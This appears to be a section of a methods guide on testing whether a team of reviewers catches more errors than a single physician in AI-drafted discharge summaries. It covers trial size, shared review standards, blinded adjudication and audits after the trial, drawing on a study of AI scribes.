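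Staff time should include the minutes spent by the reviewers, the signer and anyone who answers a question. The researchers should list these minutes by role, because ten minutes of a clerk's time costs the hospital less than ten of a physician's. They also shouldn't assume that good drafts are quick to check. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), three physicians rated AI drafts for 24 cases as about equal to their own work, but reviewing saved them no time because they still had to verify everything.

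Finally, the researchers have to compare the edited text with the original to find errors that the reviewers introduced. Suppose the original has 100 errors. A physician who fixes 60 and adds 2 leaves 42. A team that fixes 75 but adds 20, perhaps because several people edit the same paragraph, leaves 45, so its summaries are worse despite its higher detection rate.

### How many reviewers the trial needs

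Suppose the hospital wants to detect an improvement from 60% of errors caught to 75%. It accepts a 5% risk of seeing a difference that isn't there, and wants an 80% chance (called power) of detecting a real difference of this size. If all judgments were independent, each group would need this many seeded errors:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.75 × 0.25) ÷ (0.75 − 0.60)² ≈ 149

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The second bracket measures how much the results would vary by chance.

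Judgments by the same person aren't independent, because careful reviewers tend to catch more errors than careless ones. If each reviewer sees ten errors and the correlation between a reviewer's judgments is 0.1, the hospital has to multiply the number of judgments by 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.1, or 1.9. Each group then needs about 284 judgments, which takes 29 reviewers.

The correlation is a plausible guess. The 12 radiologists who looked for missing words scored from 42% to 92%. By a rough calculation, that spread corresponds to a correlation of about 0.1, or somewhat less because some of the spread is due to chance.

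Giving each reviewer more errors saves fewer people than one might hope.

| Errors per reviewer | Judgments per group | Reviewers per group |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 209 | 42 |
| 10 | 284 | 29 |
| 20 | 433 | 22 |
| 40 | 731 | 19 |

At this correlation, the test would need at least about 15 people, regardless of the number of errors per reviewer. For the divided team, each "reviewer" in the table is a whole team, so 29 teams would need 29 pharmacists, 29 nurses and so on. Most hospitals would have to join with others to run the test. If each of 29 physicians read 20 summaries at ten minutes apiece, the physicians' group alone would take about 97 hours.

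The researchers should draw each reviewer's set from a pool of far more than ten errors. If every reviewer saw the same ten, the researchers would learn how well people catch those ten but little about how well they catch others.

These numbers also apply only to a single comparison of all errors together. If two of each team's ten errors are cross-section errors, 29 teams make 58 judgments about them, which is enough to reliably detect only differences of roughly 27 percentage points or more. The researchers could plant more cross-section errors than occur naturally, then adjust the overall result to match how common such errors are in the hospital's real drafts.

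A hospital might be satisfied if the team did no worse than the physician and saved physician time, but showing that the team is no worse is harder than showing a large improvement. To rule out a loss of more than ten percentage points when both actually catch 60% of errors, each group would need about 377 independent judgments, or 72 reviewers with ten errors each.

### How much the review standard changes the count

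Even a large trial can produce misleading results if people judge its flags by different standards. The clearest evidence comes from an August 2026 audit of three commercial AI scribes, which write notes from conversations between clinicians and patients. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran the same 142 recorded or scripted consultations through all three products and got 565 notes.

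A model, Claude Opus 5, read every note 12 times, looking for a particular kind of error in each of 11 readings and for anything else in the last. It proposed 13,678 errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to check. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 then each tried to refute each of these, and a third model decided when they disagreed. The models upheld 618 findings, which the researchers reduced to about 265 separate errors by grouping repeats. Of the notes, 177 (31.3%) had at least one error that was upheld.

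The largest group of errors concerned allergies and medicines. One note, for example, gave half the prescribed dose of paracetamol. Other notes described physical examinations during telephone consultations, or listed an ECG as done when the patient still had to arrange it. Errors like these would be realistic ones to plant in test summaries. The products had no access to patient records, and such access would have prevented some of the invented names. The consultations were also in primary and outpatient care, so 31.3% isn't an estimate for hospital summaries.

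The researchers then took 115 of the notes, with 1,295 proposed errors, and changed only the instruction to the reviewing model. The strict instruction was to reject a proposed error if there was any defensible reason to. The lenient one was to keep any that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected, however minor.

| Reviewer and instruction | Proposed errors upheld | Notes with at least one |
|---|---|---|
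| Claude Opus 5, strict | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5, strict | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both, with a third model to decide, strict | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% |

The same model, with the same notes and transcripts, upheld 121 errors under a strict instruction and 1,023 under a lenient one. The lenient review kept every error that the strict panel had upheld and added 889. Neither count is the true one, because reviewers can reasonably disagree about, for example, whether a fact under the wrong heading needs to be moved.

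The standard also affected how the products compared. Under the strict instruction, the share of proposed errors that the researchers upheld was about 4.5 times as high for the worst product as for the best. Under the lenient one, the ratio fell to 1.2 and the two worse products swapped ranks. In a trial of divided review, a pharmacist who flags every irregularity could make the team seem far better than a physician who flags only dangers, even if both noticed the same things.

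Different standards may explain much of the disagreement between studies. *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology* (Biro, 2025) reports that omissions made up 83% of one scribe product's errors and 54% of another's, compared with 23.1% in the August audit. The products and consultations differed, but the audit's strict panel also upheld only 6.1% of proposed omissions, compared with 24.6% of proposed fabrications.

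### One written standard and blinded adjudication

All five groups therefore need the same written standard, and the people who judge their flags need to apply it without knowing which group raised each flag. The standard has to cover at least three questions.

The first concerns reasonable inference, such as writing "heart failure clinic" when the record has only the clinic's address. Fox and colleagues cite a scribe company's study in which counting reasonable inferences as supported reduced the share of notes flagged from 35.2% to 9.1%.

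The standard must also specify whether a fact in the wrong section counts as missing. In a sample of 40 omissions that the audit's panel rejected, 10 were rejected because the fact was elsewhere in the note. This matters especially for divided review because a pharmacist who finds no clindamycin allergy in the allergy list will call it missing, while a physician who has read about it in the narrative may not. The standard determines whether the pharmacist's report counts as a caught error or a false alarm.

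The remaining question is how serious an omission has to be to count. *OmitEHR* (2026) shows how much depends on the answer. Two physicians independently reviewed up to ten possible omissions, flagged by two detection tools, in each of 25 AI-written summaries.

| Omissions confirmed per summary | OmitEHR | Comparison tool | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| By at least one physician | 5.64 | 3.32 | 1.7 |
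| By both physicians | 2.84 | 0.68 | 4.2 |

OmitEHR does better under either rule, but its advantage is far larger if both physicians have to agree. If the researchers in a hospital's trial could choose the rule after seeing the results, they could make the winner's advantage look larger or smaller.

Reviewers can agree that a summary is good and still disagree about a particular sentence, so high agreement about whole summaries doesn't remove the need for a standard. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* reports that reviewers at a Dutch hospital agreed closely on the overall scores of 292 pairs of summaries (about 0.86 on a scale where 1 is perfect). But Fox and colleagues found agreement of only 0.24 when ten clinicians judged whether individual flagged errors were genuine.

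To keep the judges blind to who raised each flag, the researchers should rewrite every flag in the same form, with the passage, the alleged problem and the source. They should also merge duplicates, so that a judge can't recognize the team by its several flags about one drug. Two clinicians should independently judge each flag, with a third to settle disagreements. At least one should know the flag's subject, because a physician isn't automatically the best judge of a pharmacist's flag about a dose.

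The researchers should also mix in false flags about statements they know are right. In the audit, one clinician accepted 29 of 30 alleged errors, and another accepted 16 of 16, including all 13 that the panel had rejected. Those 13 may well have been real errors by an ordinary standard. But as Fox and colleagues acknowledge, the result could also mean that clinicians tend to accept whatever someone asks them to check. If judges in the trial also accept the false flags, their acceptance of the other flags is weak evidence that those errors are real.

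### Adopting, narrowing or dropping divided review

The hospital should decide before the trial which results would change its practice. The cutoffs will depend on its staff and patients, but the decisions could follow this pattern.

| Result | Decision |
|---|---|
| The team catches clearly more serious errors than the physician, no fewer cross-section errors, and leaves fewer errors in the final text, at an affordable cost in time | Adopt it |
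| Pharmacists beat both the physician and the AI on medicines, but clerks with AI do worse than the AI alone on specialist claims | Keep the pharmacists and limit clerks to simple comparisons |
| The team does better within sections but misses more cross-section errors | Improve the final reading and test again |
| A physician with the same total minutes does as well as the team | Drop the division, unless the team's time costs much less |
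| The team catches no more serious errors and creates more work or new mistakes | Drop it |

If less-expert reviewers using AI do no better than the AI alone, the hospital could send the errors the AI flags straight to someone with authority to fix them. A pharmacist who is better than the AI at catching serious errors is worth keeping as a reviewer, even if the AI catches more of the minor ones.

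A result that could easily be due to chance doesn't justify adopting or dropping divided review. If the team catches 66% of errors and the physician 60%, a trial of the size described can't show whether the team is better, equal or slightly worse. The hospital could enlarge the trial, or keep current practice where patients could come to serious harm and use the cheaper arrangement for the rest.

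Catching more planted errors also would not prove that divided review benefits patients. Pharmacists' medication reconciliation reduced discrepancies without clearly reducing readmissions, and divided review may do the same. The hospital can still reasonably adopt it to get more accurate summaries.

### What to monitor afterwards

Reviewers may become less careful once the trial ends. Participants at a UK regulator's workshop, cited by Fox and colleagues, warned that clinicians check less as a product proves reliable. The hospital should repeat a small test at intervals, planting errors in copies of summaries kept outside the live record. It should also repeat the test whenever it changes the drafting model, the checking software or the instructions to either.

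The hospital should also save the AI's unedited drafts. Yesil recommends comparing them with the final records to find the errors that reviewers leave in. Someone outside the team can check a random sample this way, using the trial's written standard. If the hospital changes the standard, it should re-check some old summaries against the new one, or it may mistake a stricter reviewer for a worse product.

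Small samples measure error rates imprecisely. In the scribe experiment, 27.8% of the 115 notes had an error, with an uncertainty range of 20.5% to 36.6%. A monthly audit of that size could easily miss a rise of several percentage points. The hospital should combine several months of audits to track the overall rate, but investigate every serious error immediately.

Software makes larger audits affordable. Fox and colleagues spent about $530 to find and check errors in all 565 notes. A hospital would need permission to send real records to the companies that run the models, and its staff would have to confirm some of the findings. According to Fox and colleagues, NHS England's guidance requires organizations that adopt AI scribes to get the supplier's error rates and keep auditing their own documentation.

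Events after discharge may be the most useful measure of cross-section errors. For each high-risk dependency, such as a potassium test before a drug restarts, the hospital can check whether the test was done on time and whether the named person acted on the result. It can also record how often primary care physicians and pharmacies call to ask what a summary means. If tests are missed or calls increase, the hospital should return review of the affected content to a single physician until it finds the cause.
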